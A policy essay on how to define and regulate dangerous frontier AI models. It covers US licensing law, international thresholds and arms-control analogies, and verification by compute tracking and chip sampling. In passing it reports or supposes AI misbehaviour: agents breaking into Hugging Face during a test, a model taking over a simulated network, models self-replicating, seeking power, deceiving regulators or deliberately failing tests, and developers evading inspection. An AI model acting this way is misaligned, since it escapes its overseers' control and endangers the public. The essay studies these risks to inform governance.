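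Even so, a hostile official can easily block a model under a licensing system by leaving the application unanswered. To issue a stop order, the official has to sign a decision that a court can check. Narrow grounds also make it easier to expose a false excuse. A judge can examine whether a model helps novices make a weapon, but would find it much harder to assess the official's claim if the legal test is only whether the model is "unsafe".

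### Foreign and downloadable models

Castro argues that pre-approval would burden American companies while foreign developers kept releasing open-weight models. A narrow definition has the same problem. Either kind of law can stop a foreign company from selling access to a model in the United States, but neither can remove model weights that criminals already have.

Foreign competition reduces the share of risk that a review can remove. Suppose attackers would use an American model for a year, but an equally capable foreign model is available after four months. Blocking the American model prevents at most a third of the risk. If the review prevents only half of that, *r* falls to one sixth, and the probability needed to justify the review triples. If the delay costs $50 million, that probability rises to 30 percent for a $1 billion harm and 0.3 percent for a $100 billion harm.

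This weakens the case for regulation but does not defeat it, especially for the largest harms. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in Lawfare that the United States cannot stop frontier AI from spreading through export controls, but can regulate it at home without stifling competition.

Prior permission has its clearest advantage with American open-weight models, because officials cannot recall them after release. Requiring it would be controversial. Masnick (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that when the administration considered limiting these models in July 2026, Nvidia organised an open letter against the idea. OpenAI and Google signed the letter a few days after it came out, but Anthropic did not sign it.

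### Prior restraint on speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution makes it very hard for the government to block speech or publication in advance, which lawyers call prior restraint. Castro compares AI models to publishing, and Out of Control argues that an approval process like the one for drugs would probably be unconstitutional. Courts would first have to decide whether a model counts as speech.

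Mark and Scher think First Amendment protection varies across the parts of an AI system. It probably covers training algorithms, because engineers write and discuss them. It probably doesn't cover weights, which are instructions to a machine that no person can read as an argument. It probably does cover a model's answers, as an extension of the user's speech. When Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025, the Supreme Court had never ruled on whether software or a model's answers are speech.

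If a model counts as speech, the government would have to meet a very demanding test to ban its publication. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish secret documents about the Vietnam War. Under the standard that Mark and Scher draw from the case, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979, a lower court blocked a magazine article said to explain how to make a hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information.

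Courts treat licensing systems more leniently if they include four safeguards:

- clear standards for granting or refusing permission
- a prompt decision
- access to a court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

The last of these poses a problem for the strongest licensing proposals, which would make developers prove that their models are safe. A licensing system that does not depend on the content of speech does not need these safeguards. A law limiting how a model copies itself might qualify because it regulates behaviour, but one that stops a model from explaining how to make a pathogen looks more like a rule about content.

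To defend a rule about content, the government has to show a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than it needs to, which is difficult but possible. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a law that prevented a human rights group from training designated terrorist organisations in peaceful conflict resolution, and the Court did not require proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think biological weapons would fit that precedent well, while some judges might find loss of control too speculative.

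Courts have also upheld restrictions on software because of what it does, including files that help people make untraceable guns. So the Constitution probably does not rule out licensing, but it favours precise grounds for refusal. A law that named biological weapons assistance as a ground for refusal and gave officials a deadline to decide would be much more likely to survive a legal challenge than one that let them refuse any model they considered dangerous.

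### How much Congress can leave to an agency

Congress cannot solve the definition problem by simply telling an agency to "make AI safe". In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of major economic or political significance. The Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency's general power to set the "best system of emission reduction" did not let it make the country shift from coal to other sources of electricity.

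Licensing frontier models would almost certainly raise a major question of this kind, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the power to license them. President Biden based his 2023 reporting rules on the Defense Production Act, but Congress wrote that law mainly to secure supplies for national defence. Using it to keep a model off the market would be much harder to justify.

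The June 2026 export letter shows how far officials may stretch an existing statute when none fits. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the Commerce Department cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, but its letter covered all foreign nationals. Rozenshtein notes that in January the House of Representatives had thought it necessary to pass a bill extending export controls to remote use.

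Congress can leave some tests for an agency to choose. Mark and Scher think the statute only needs to make clear that restricting models is part of the agency's job. The agency would then need evidence for each criterion, because courts can strike down arbitrary rules. A statute could therefore name biological weapons assistance as a reason to stop a model and let officials decide which tests to use. But courts would probably reject a claim that the same clause covered job losses.

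### Mixed designs

Several proposals combine wide coverage with narrow grounds for stopping a model. Beier and MacCarthy would require a licence and an independent audit for every frontier model, but limit the standards to cybersecurity, biological risks and loss of control. Approval would be automatic if a set time passed after the developer submitted the audit. Similarly, American merger law usually lets companies complete a deal if officials do not object during a waiting period.

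*Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026) proposes using compute to decide which models outside experts must test. The government could then block a model that poses an unacceptable risk in one of four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that speeds up the other three.

The rule from earlier in the section can compare these designs with the simpler ones. Suppose developers release 30 models in a year. Three of them each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other 27 each have a 0.01 percent chance. A full review again costs $50 million and removes half the risk. There are three possible laws:

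- A narrow definition misses one of the three dangerous models, so officials review only two.
- A broad licence makes officials review all 30.
- A mixed law requires a $1 million test of every model, which causes no delay. The tests flag all three dangerous models and two low-risk ones, and officials review those five.

| Law | Total cost | Net benefit if a catastrophe costs $50 billion | Net benefit if it costs $1 trillion |
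|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow definition | $100 million | $400 million | $9.9 billion |
| Broad licence | $1.5 billion | A loss of $683 million | $14.85 billion |
| Mixed law | $280 million | $475 million | $14.82 billion |

For a $50 billion catastrophe, the broad licence costs more than it saves because officials spend most of their effort on low-risk models. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, it does slightly better than the mixed law, and its advantage grows as the possible harm increases. So someone who believes AI could kill most of humanity can reasonably prefer a broad licence even if they accept everything its critics say about delay.

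The mixed law's benefit depends on how well its tests work. If they also miss one of the dangerous models, its net benefit for a $50 billion catastrophe falls to $275 million, less than the narrow definition's. Legislators should choose the mixed law only if they expect testing to find dangers that a written definition would miss.

Auditors also need a way to make companies act on their findings. A Fortune commentary (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act's independent verifiers by noting that public companies do not decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, verifiers under the bill's June discussion draft would have judged whether a developer's precautions were adequate, but nothing in the draft would have forced the company to follow their advice.

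Ball (2025) would rely more on incentives. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes voluntary certification by private bodies that the government authorises. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. By June 2026, Ball had also suggested that the government could buy only from certified companies or make certification compulsory for the largest ones. He expects that uncertified developers would struggle to find insurance and large customers.

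Americans for Responsible Innovation opposes the legal protection because it thinks following federal rules should not shield a company from liability. That seems right while the tests are still poor. A certificate might show only that a developer followed its own safety framework, and victims of a disaster should not lose their claims because that framework was weak. Ball accepts that auditors would at first mostly check whether companies followed their own frameworks, but he expects the auditors to learn enough within a few years to help write common standards.

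Someone also has to keep the definitions current. Ball draws on Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of regulation, who separates democratic questions, such as how much catastrophic risk to tolerate, from the technical work of carrying out the public's decision. Under that division, Congress would keep control of the harm figures while an agency chose the tests and passing scores. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) notes that the June 2026 executive order already creates the kind of benchmark a mandatory system would need for cyber risk.

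Congress could explicitly authorize the agency to add unlisted dangers for 12 months, after which each addition would expire unless Congress approved it. If AI agents began secretly coordinating attacks in a way that no existing definition covered, officials could respond within weeks, but they could not permanently expand their own powers.

A mixed law should also treat open-weight models differently. For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, automatic approval after 30 days would protect the developer from slow or hostile officials, who could still issue a stop order later. But if tests show that an open-weight model may have a listed capability, the developer should have to wait for officials to decide, with a deadline that a court can enforce.

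## How could governments agree on common thresholds?

A national law cannot remove a model whose weights are published abroad, so governments have good reason to want other countries to stop the same models they would. Outside the EU, no group of governments has agreed on a binding capability threshold. Governments came closest in Seoul in May 2024, and most of their later agreements are vaguer.

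### What governments have agreed

At the AI Seoul Summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU recognised the need to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They said a model could pose such risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or replicating without permission.

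These descriptions are specific enough for a tester to start designing tasks, but the ministers didn't set a test or a score. They also didn't list cyber offence, and China did not sign. The ministers meant to develop proposals before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but that summit produced no thresholds. By then, according to CSIS, international meetings had turned from safety towards investment and adoption. Twenty companies separately promised, at or after Seoul, to set their own thresholds, which is why so many now have safety frameworks.

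The United States and China resumed talks on AI in 2026. In July, the analyst Paul Triolo expected them to look for some basic terms, "like what defines a frontier AI model" (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). Neither government has published such a definition. The two countries held the first session in September as part of their trade negotiations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Economic officials discussed sharing information about risks and giving early warning of threats (Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*).

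During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the two presidents agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear how serious an incident would have to be for the channel to be used, or what each side would have to tell the other.

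The two governments' accounts use different names for the technology. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a channel for "SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, which the White House said both countries had agreed to use. The Chinese State Council's version, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares with the American one, is nearly identical but uses "AI" throughout. This difference could cause serious problems in a treaty, because the Sanders and Casar bill uses "superintelligence" for systems that match or exceed people across many tasks, and a lawyer could therefore read "SI incidents" as covering every chatbot or almost nothing.

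Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

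Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added a day later that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how this would work. "Involved" could describe an officer who examines each target or one who approves a list of a thousand. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had agreed on a narrower statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which leaves much less to interpret because it covers only one decision.

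Britain hopes to reach a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage risks; and the public can be confident that AI is a force for good, kept away from bad actors. These are principles and lack definitions. The AI Security Institute could supply those in the proposed international standards it is due to publish before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

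### Red lines from scientists and China's own categories

Scientists have been more willing than governments to be specific. In March 2024, researchers from China and the West, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and proposed five red lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
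- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

Models may already have crossed the cyber line, which concerns what a model is able to do. GPT-6.2 Astra took over a fairly secure simulated network in all 12 attempts, and a similar attack on a real company could easily be expensive. The line on power concerns how a model actually behaves, so testers would need evidence of its tendencies. The words "unduly" and "substantially" are also open to dispute. A government that signed this list today would have to withdraw several products or explain why the list didn't apply to them.

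The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* launched at the United Nations in September 2025 with the support of more than 200 prominent people. It asked governments to reach an enforceable international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. It gave examples but left the choice of red lines to governments. A few weeks before the deadline, governments were still discussing principles.

China has also published categories of frontier risk. In September 2025, its cybersecurity standards committee issued the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance rather than law. The risks it lists include people losing control of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and AI itself escaping human control. Two months earlier, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI had published a more technical framework. It sets "yellow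 lines", which act as early warnings, and "red lines" that models must not cross. It covers areas including cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research.

| Text | Who is behind it | Dangers it names | Definition or principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Chemical and biological weapons; evading oversight | Describes capabilities, with no test or score |
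| US–China agreement, September 2026 | Both presidents | "Incidents" | Neither: a channel with no stated trigger |
| Shenzhen talks, November 2026 | Both presidents | AI in military decisions | Principle |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed by Britain | Loss of control; misuse | Principle |
| Beijing red lines, 2024 | Scientists | Replication and self-improvement, power seeking, weapons, cyberattacks, deception | Short definitions, with no test or score |
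| Global Call, 2025 | Public figures and organisations | Left to governments | Principle, with a deadline |
| Shanghai framework, 2025 | A Chinese laboratory and a consultancy | Cyber, biological, chemical, manipulation, deception, replication, AI research | Definitions with two levels of threshold |

Chinese and Western lists of dangerous AI capabilities overlap a good deal. Every list that names specific capabilities includes biological and chemical weapons and some form of escape from human control. Since both sides already recognize these dangers, negotiators could focus on agreeing how much capability is too much and how to tell when an AI system has reached that level.

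### Four ways to align

Governments could adopt **a shared list of dangerous capabilities**. Each would promise to stop or restrict any model that had one of them, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. Every country would then target the same dangers, but unless the list also specified tests, two governments could still reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

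Governments could instead agree on **a common test with national cut-offs**. Suppose a model takes over a standard simulated network in 35 percent of attempts. A country with a 30 percent cut-off would restrict the model, while a country with a 50 percent cut-off would not. They would still disagree about how much risk to accept, but each could see how far apart their cut-offs were. This approach suits governments that distrust each other's laws but can agree on measurements.

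Under **mutual recognition**, one government accepts another's evaluation. If five governments each assigned 12 evaluators to a model for ten weeks, as in the earlier staffing example, 60 people would do work that 12 could do. Members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) have done this for chemicals since 1981. If a safety study in one country follows the agreed methods, the other members accept it, but each government makes its own decision about the chemical. AI evaluations could work the same way. As Singer and colleagues note, many governments will want confidence that a model has had proper safety testing before they allow it into their markets, and most of them cannot test one themselves.

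Finally, governments could keep **parallel export-control lists**, each requiring a licence to send the same items abroad. In January 2025, the Biden administration announced export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but in May the Trump administration said it would rescind them. Export lists don't restrict models that stay in the country where they were developed. They are also meant to keep technology away from rivals, so they are of little use for reaching an agreement with one.

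| Approach | What governments must agree on | What each still decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared list | Which capabilities are unacceptable | How to test for them | The same words can produce different verdicts |
| Common test | How to measure a capability | What score is too high | A model one country restricts may be on sale next door |
| Mutual recognition | Testing standards and trust in the testers | Whether to allow the model | A careless tester misleads everyone |
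| Parallel export lists | Which items need a licence | Who gets one | No effect on use at home |

Governments could combine a shared list, a common test and mutual recognition, since the list works better with a common test and the test makes mutual recognition much easier. Existing laws already differ less on what developers should do than on which models to cover. CSIS found four duties across the frameworks it compared: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and reducing them. Governments could use these duties as a basis for recognising each other's paperwork, but the duties don't establish when a model should be stopped.

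### What the AI institutes learned from testing together

In November 2024, government bodies from nine countries and the EU formed a network of AI safety institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The founders included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. The network has run at least three joint exercises, which are the best evidence so far on whether different governments can measure the same thing.

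In the first joint test, testers from the United States, Britain and Singapore examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its general knowledge, its tendency to make up facts about a document it was given, and its performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results, even though they all tested the same published weights.

The second exercise, in early 2025, put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. The testers checked whether the models would invade privacy, help with crimes or infringe copyright, and whether prompts could bypass their safeguards. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and so did the AI grader, which did not always agree with human reviewers. A government that tested only in English could therefore pass a model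 that behaves worse in the languages its citizens speak.

The third exercise, later in 2025, moved on to agents. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led tests on cyber offence. The participants used public sets of tasks, concentrated on how to run such tests, and did not try to rank the models. Their list of participants did not include the United States.

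None of these exercises tested whether a model had crossed a threshold for weapons or loss of control. British and American testers came closer in late 2024, when they tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, including for biological and cyber abilities. Each country's institute relied largely on its own tests and reported its own results. So even two close allies testing the same models have not shown publicly that they would reach the same verdict when applying the same threshold.

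### Chemical weapons: a short list under a broad ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is probably the best model for a treaty that is both narrow and broad. It bans any toxic chemical made or kept for use as a weapon, whether or not the treaty lists it. It allows the same chemical for peaceful purposes, as long as the types and amounts fit those purposes. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion.

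Inspectors can't check every chemical plant for bad intentions, so the Chemical Weapons Convention also has three schedules, or lists of particular chemicals with quantity limits.

| Schedule | Example | Peaceful uses | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Almost none | A country may hold no more than 1 tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals together, for research, medicine or protection |
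| 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | Some | Plants declare more than 1 tonne a year; for the most dangerous chemicals, 100 kg or 1 kg |
| 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | Large-scale | Plants declare production above 30 tonnes a year |

An AI treaty could copy the principle that duties get lighter as peaceful uses grow. It could forbid models that help novices make a pathogen, except in a few approved laboratories, and require governments to declare models with strong but widely useful cyber skills.

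Quantity limits like those for chemical weapons would not work for AI models, because making a tonne of sarin takes a factory and raw materials, while copying a model takes a few minutes and some storage. A treaty could instead limit who holds the weights of a listed model and how many people can use it without safeguards.

The history of the schedules also shows why the broad ban is worth having. In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on any schedule. The general purpose criterion already made it illegal as a weapon, but member states did not agree to add Novichok agents to the schedules until November 2019. That change, the first since the treaty began, took effect in June 2020. A treaty that banned only scheduled chemicals would not have covered the agent until more than two years after the attack, and AI capabilities change much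 faster than nerve agents.

### Wassenaar: how a precise definition went wrong

The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996, keep common lists of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. China is not a member. Each member puts the lists into its own law and decides which exports to license. Members change the lists by consensus, and because Russia is a member, governments on opposite sides of a war now have to agree on every change.

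In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement tried to stop companies from selling hacking tools to repressive governments by adding equipment and technology related to "intrusion software" to their export control list. They defined this as software that avoids detection and either takes data from a device or changes how it runs. When the United States proposed rules to apply the controls in 2015, security researchers objected that the definition covered their own work. Someone who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might have needed an export licence before explaining it to the company.

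American officials withdrew the proposal and reopened negotiations. In 2017 the members added exceptions for disclosing software flaws and responding to cyberattacks. The United States published its own rule in October 2021, eight years after the original decision. AI thresholds that mention finding flaws and writing exploits would raise the same problem, because defenders do both.

Consensus has become so difficult that some members now act outside the arrangement. In September 2024 the United States introduced controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment, but waived the licence requirement for many exports to countries with equivalent controls. The waiver gives other governments a reason to match the American list without a treaty, an approach that works among allies but does not bring in rivals.

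### The 150-kiloton limit that nobody could measure

In July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear weapons tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. The threshold was very clear, but the treaty did not enter into force until December 1990, largely because the two sides could not agree on how to measure yields.

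American scientists used distant earthquake sensors to estimate the size of Soviet nuclear explosions. They knew how strong a signal an explosion of a given size produced at their own site in Nevada. But the hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs more of the signal than the colder rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so a Soviet test looked bigger than an American one of the same size.

The error could be large because the magnitude scale is logarithmic. Suppose magnitude rises by 0.8 when yield grows tenfold, and the rock in Kazakhstan adds 0.3 to each reading. Someone who uses the Nevada formula will overestimate the yield by a factor of:

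10^(0.3 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 2.4

A legal test of 150 kilotons would look like a test of about 355 kilotons. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, even though many seismologists argued that the two sites needed different formulas.

The two governments broke the deadlock by measuring each other's tests. In August 1988, Soviet scientists went to Nevada to measure an American explosion, and in September, American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. They used earthquake sensors and also measured the yield more directly, with a cable lowered into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the scientists calculated the yield from the wave's speed. The results let each side calibrate its distant sensors. A new protocol in 1990 allowed on-site measurement of tests planned above 50 kilotons, and the US Senate then approved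 the treaty unanimously.

Negotiators on AI could copy two details. Because yield predictions are imperfect, the 1974 signatories agreed not to treat one or two slight, accidental excesses a year as violations. An AI treaty will need a similar allowance, because a model can turn out more capable than its developer expected. The scientists of 1988 measured an explosion's size without learning how the bomb worked. AI testers likewise need to find out what a model can do without obtaining its weights or training methods.

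The comparison is limited because an explosion's yield doesn't change afterwards, while a model's measured ability can grow as people build better tools for it. Joint measurement is therefore more important for AI, and governments would have to keep repeating it.

### Can rivals agree more easily on a short list or on licensing?

Governments would commit to less by agreeing to a short list of forbidden capabilities than by making a general promise to control AI. Neither the United States nor China gains anything if a model helps an amateur make a virus, and an agreement limited to preventing that would leave both free to compete on everything else. A ban on two or three capabilities would also be easier to reconcile with Trump's opposition to global regulation than an international licensing system would.

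Agreement will be harder on the other dangers. Both governments hack foreign networks, so neither will readily give up models that are good at it. Both see faster AI research as an advantage over the other. The easiest list to negotiate would therefore include biological weapons and probably models that spread without permission. It would leave out automated research, which Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called a "dangerous tipping point" in November.

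A short list also forces rivals to discuss tests they would rather keep secret. The detailed marking scheme for a realistic biology test could help someone make a weapon. A cyber test might use software flaws that a spy agency is still exploiting, and the American cyber threshold is classified. A government that shares its questions also risks the other side's developers training their models on the answers, or teaching them to fail deliberately.

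Testers can get around part of this by using harmless stand-ins, as Hong and colleagues did in their trial with novices. They could also calibrate secret tests against each other without exchanging them, much as the scientists of 1988 calibrated their sensors. Both governments would run their own tests on the same open-weight models and share only the scores. Suppose the results are:

| Open-weight model | Score on the American test | Score on the Chinese test |
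|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 35 |
| B | 40 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 85 |

Here, each 20 points on the American test corresponds to 25 on the Chinese one. An American cut-off of 50, halfway between the scores of models B and C, matches a Chinese score of about 72.5. Each government could then set an equivalent threshold without seeing the questions on the other's test.

This works only if the two tests rank models in roughly the same order. If they disagreed on even a few models, that would show the tests measure different skills. Open-weight models also trail the best closed ones, so governments would sometimes have to extend the line beyond the models they had both tested. One side could also report false scores, though that would be risky when the other side can test the same model. Still, the method is cheap and involves no company secrets, and China's strong open-weight models would give both sides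 good models to test. The two governments could start at the next round of their dialogue.

Licensing avoids most of these problems. Each government would promise to run its own approval system, with its own tests, and no secrets would leave the country. A good licensing agency could also stop a model that poses a danger no treaty covers.

If two countries both licensed AI developers, it would be very hard to tell whether their systems were equally strict. Suppose one country refuses 3 of 30 applications in a year and the other refuses none. The second country's regulator might be lax, or its developers might be more careful, or they might have withdrawn bad applications early. A regulator might also mainly be looking for something other than dangerous capabilities. China's filing system, for instance, mostly checks what a chatbot says. Each government would suspect the other of approving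 whatever its own companies built, and would feel pressure to do the same.

The two approaches are easier to combine in an international agreement than the domestic debate suggests. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments accept the same prohibitions, and each enforces them through its own laws and national authority. An AI treaty could similarly name a few forbidden capabilities and let each country choose between licences and stop orders. Governments would compare which models each had restricted and why, without having to judge each other's institutions.

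The right officials would also have to take part in the talks. When the United States and China met in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Economic officials have led the talks in 2026, and they cannot settle technical questions such as how many attempts a tester should make. Brookings also lists open-source models, China's access to American models, and export controls on chips among the issues the two countries need to resolve. Any of these could hold up an agreement on thresholds, and the United States tightened its chip controls just before the Shenzhen meeting.

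### What should trigger the incident channel

Governments could most easily begin with the incident channel, because it already exists on paper and needs only a list of events to report. The Cold War hotline of 1963 also began without a list, but Washington and Moscow later added precise duties. In 1971 they agreed to tell each other at once about any accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. In 1988 they agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile. Neither agreement required them to trust each other's judgement about what was dangerous, since whether a missile has been launched is a question of fact.

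Washington and Beijing could write a comparable list for AI. They might report:

- a model that gains unauthorised access to systems in the other country
- a model that spreads itself or another model to outside computers without permission
- the theft of weights from a developer whose models have crossed a listed threshold.

If AI agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese cloud company during a test, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, Chinese officials who had no warning might reasonably take it for an attack by the American government. An early call could prevent retaliation, even if nobody yet knew what had gone wrong. The caller would have to admit a failure to a rival, so both sides would probably need to promise not to treat a report as a confession.

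### How governments could check on each other

A government would want to confirm that the other side had declared its most capable models, tested them honestly, and restricted the ones that crossed a threshold. Restrictions are fairly easy to check when a company sells a model to the public, because foreign officials can try to use it. Undeclared models and internal use are much harder to detect.

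Large training runs leave some evidence. A leading AI chip of 2023 can sustain about 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training. To finish a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days, a developer would need:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 32,000 chips

Including cooling and networking, each chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so the cluster would draw about 45 megawatts. A data centre of that size is hard to hide from satellites and electricity companies. But if algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer could reach the same ability with about 5,400 chips after a year and 900 after two. Those 900 chips would draw about 1.3 megawatts, which a large office building might use.

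Power use can reveal attempts to build something beyond today's frontier, but it will help little in finding copies of existing systems. Inspectors who relied on it would miss a small cluster that trained a dangerous biology model.

Inspectors could look inside the data centres they do know about. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed in 2023 that chips should keep records of the models they train, so that inspectors could examine a random sample and check whether the records matched what the developer had declared. If 3 percent of the chips in a data centre had worked on a forbidden run, an inspector who examined 100 of them would find at least one with probability:

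1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 95 percent

Inspecting only a sample of chips makes inspection affordable, but governments would first need chips that keep trustworthy records and a full list of who owns them. That list is hard to compile because China increasingly makes its own chips and smugglers move others, and inspectors cannot sample chips that nobody has declared.

A developer could submit a weak model for evaluation and then use a stronger one. A cryptographic fingerprint, which is a short code calculated from the model's weights, would help detect this. Evaluators could record the code during a test, and inspectors could later recalculate it on the developer's servers to check that it matches. Changing even one weight changes the code, so developers would have to declare each new version.

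None of these methods would catch a determined government every time, but they might still be good enough. A small breach of the 150-kiloton nuclear limit would not have given either side a decisive advantage, so each could accept some uncertainty. A hidden model that greatly speeds up AI research might give its owner such an advantage, so negotiators would want far stronger checks before agreeing to limit such models. This is another reason to start with biological weapons and unauthorised spreading, where a government would gain little by cheating.

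### Countries outside the agreement

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the world's frontier developers, but France, Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates also have companies or institutes that train large models. One of these developers could publish the weights of a model that the two governments had agreed to keep off the market.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade with non-members. Members may not send Schedule 1 chemicals to countries outside the treaty, and since 2000 they may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with them either. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, American chemical companies supported the treaty partly because they feared losing foreign customers. The treaty now has 193 members, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside it.

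Members of an AI agreement could do something similar by restricting advanced chips, cloud computing and access to their best models for countries that refused to apply the thresholds. The United States has the most to withhold, because its companies design most of the leading chips. But it already withholds many of them from China for other reasons. It would have to decide whether accepting the thresholds would entitle even a rival to the chips. If not, the threat would put much less pressure on China, the government whose cooperation matters most.

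Smaller countries would also want something in return for following rules that two superpowers had written. Few of them can evaluate a frontier model, and Burnham has offered to open up the AI Security Institute's expertise to other governments. Shared test results would be an easy benefit to offer countries that join. Those governments would learn which models were dangerous before the models reached their hospitals and power companies.

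The G20 would bring in more countries from the start, including India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. But it works by consensus, so an American president who rejects global rules can weaken any text until it contains only principles. A smaller group could move faster by agreeing on definitions and tests first, then inviting others to adopt them. The OECD's arrangement for chemical testing came to include non-members such as India and Brazil in roughly this way.
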